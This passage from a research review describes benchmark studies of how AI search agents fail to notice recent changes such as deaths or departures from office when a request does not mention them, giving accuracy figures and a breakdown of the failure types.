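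Hu, Singh and colleagues tested a similar difficulty by giving GPT-5.4-mini fixed sets of documents instead of web search. With only the documents that supported the right answer, it scored 70.8%. Adding outdated pages lowered the score to 64.6%. When the added pages also included ones that answered a slightly different question, such as one about the United States instead of the whole world, the score fell to 55.6%. Many of these pages were newer than the correct ones, so choosing the latest page was not enough. Also adding republished old claims and invented facts lowered the score to 43.1%, and hiding the web addresses lowered it further to 34.0%.

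It is unclear whether agents fail more often at finding the right page or at using it. In live searches, Hu, Singh and colleagues found mistakes after retrieval in 88.9% of the GPT-5.4 failures they examined and mistakes in searching in 27.8%, with some runs possibly counted in both groups. These percentages are consistent with a sample of only 18 failures. Suzgun and colleagues attribute 71.5% of errors to retrieval, but they include cases in which the chatbot relied on a related page with different details. Hu, Singh and colleagues count choosing the wrong page as a mistake after retrieval if the right evidence was anywhere in the search results.

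An outdated answer can also come from the search tool. If the tool returns an old copy of a page, a model that reads it correctly will still report an old value. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026), a study of AI search services, found that Anthropic's service sometimes answered from an old stored copy of a page. The evidence for the services of OpenAI, Google and xAI was inconclusive, partly because their answers don't show when they fetched a page.

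### When the request doesn't mention the change

An agent can recognize that it needs current information when a question includes words like "latest" or "yesterday", but many ordinary requests need current information without including any such cue. For example, a person planning five days in Normandy may not know that the Bayeux Tapestry Museum is closed until October 2027. Gemini 3.1 Pro found the closure when asked about the museum, but recommended a visit when asked for an itinerary.

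*BlindToChange* (Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi, 2026) measures this difference. It uses Wikidata records of 2,078 deaths and 751 departures from office between February and June 2026. These events all came after the training cutoffs stated for four of the eight models tested; the developers of the other four state no cutoff. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote five requests for recommendations about each event, without naming the person. Requests based on a death had to involve future participation, and those based on a departure had to involve an authority that only the current office-holder has.

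One request, for instance, is for veteran British computer scientists who could write a new foreword for a book on programming languages. Tony Hoare would have been an obvious choice before he died on 5 March 2026. The matching direct question is whether he is alive.

An agent might leave Hoare out by chance, without learning of his death. To make this less likely, the researchers gave each model each request three times with search turned off, and kept the request for that model only if all three answers recommended the person. They then sampled up to 200 requests about deaths and 200 about departures for each model, with at most one per event. A judge model marked an answer wrong if it still recommended the person for a role they could no longer fill. The judge agreed with a human marker on 99% of a set of 400 of these answers.

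Phukan and colleagues tested the models in a shared scaffold with a single search tool, and also with their makers' own search services where these existed. They also compared low and high reasoning effort, which is how much a model reasons before it answers. The table shows accuracy in the shared scaffold at high effort.

| Model | Deaths, asked directly | Deaths, not mentioned | Departures, asked directly | Departures, not mentioned |
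|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 94.5% | 99.5% | 94.0% |
| GLM 5.1 | 100.0% | 86.5% | 99.5% | 93.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 100.0% | 84.0% | 100.0% | 93.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 100.0% | 78.5% | 100.0% | 87.0% |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 100.0% | 78.0% | 100.0% | 92.2% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 100.0% | 77.5% | 100.0% | 86.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.5% | 75.5% | 100.0% | 83.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 97.0% | 60.0% | 100.0% | 91.4% |

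The paper's abstract gives 27.5 points as the largest gap at high effort, but that figure is the median gap for deaths when models used their makers' search services. In the same condition, MiMo V2.5 Pro's gap was 51.5 points. The largest gap in the study was 70.0 points, for Claude Opus 4.7 in the shared scaffold at low effort.

The gaps were usually smaller for departures from office. Phukan and colleagues suggest that models check office-holders more often because offices change hands routinely, whereas a particular person's death is rare.

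### Why agents miss the change

Most of the failures on deaths happened because the agent never looked for the change. Phukan and colleagues sorted the failures in the shared scaffold into four groups:

- The agent made no search that could have revealed the change.
- It made a search that might have revealed the change indirectly, such as one for the person's recent activities.
- It asked directly whether the person was alive or still in office, but found no conclusive evidence.
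- It had evidence of the change and recommended the person anyway.

For deaths, the first group made up at least 75% of the failures in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and effort. For departures, the first two groups together made up a median of 50% of the failures.

In a typical failure, Qwen3.7-Max was asked for British artists known for iPad landscapes and recommended commissioning a new work from David Hockney, who had died on 11 June 2026. It ran four searches, including one for Hockney's landscapes, but never checked whether he was alive. DeepSeek V4 Pro did check on the car-parts maker Ed Iskenderian, but it included the year 2025 in its query. It found reports of his birthday celebrations and missed his death in February 2026. GLM 5.1 recommended the former quarterback Craig Morton even though its search results included a report of his death.

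Higher reasoning effort helped mainly because it led models to search more. On 200 requests about deaths given to five of the models, GPT-5.4's accuracy rose from 26.0% at low effort to 90.5% at high effort. Kimi K2.6, which already searched often at low effort, rose only from 78.5% to 79.0%. Claude Opus 4.7 did not search on 68% of its requests about deaths at low effort and 23% at high effort. When it searched at least twice, it got 78% to 79% right. The requests it searched on may have been easier, so forcing it to search every time might not raise its accuracy that far.

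The prompt in the shared scaffold included the current date, the model's cutoff, and an instruction to search if a fact might have changed. This general instruction wasn't enough, because the model first had to recognise that its recommendation depended on such a fact.

These failure rates measure how often agents fail to correct a strong assumption, so they don't apply to recommendations in general. The filter kept only requests for which a model named the same person every time without search, and it removed between 70% and 95% of the requests about deaths. An agent may also get credit without discovering the change if its search results suggest other people. This is probably not the usual case, because most of the correct answers still mentioned the person, typically with a note about the death or departure. Researchers could estimate the effect by giving agents similar requests about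 people whose situation hasn't changed and counting how often search alone removes them from the answer.

Phukan and colleagues consider telling agents to verify every fact behind an answer, but they haven't tested this. It would take a lot of work, because an agent would have to identify its unstated assumptions about each candidate, then find and check a replacement for each candidate it rejected. Even then, an agent can check only the assumptions it identifies. It might confirm that a wildlife reserve is open and recommend it for a safari without learning that a drought has driven most of the animals elsewhere.
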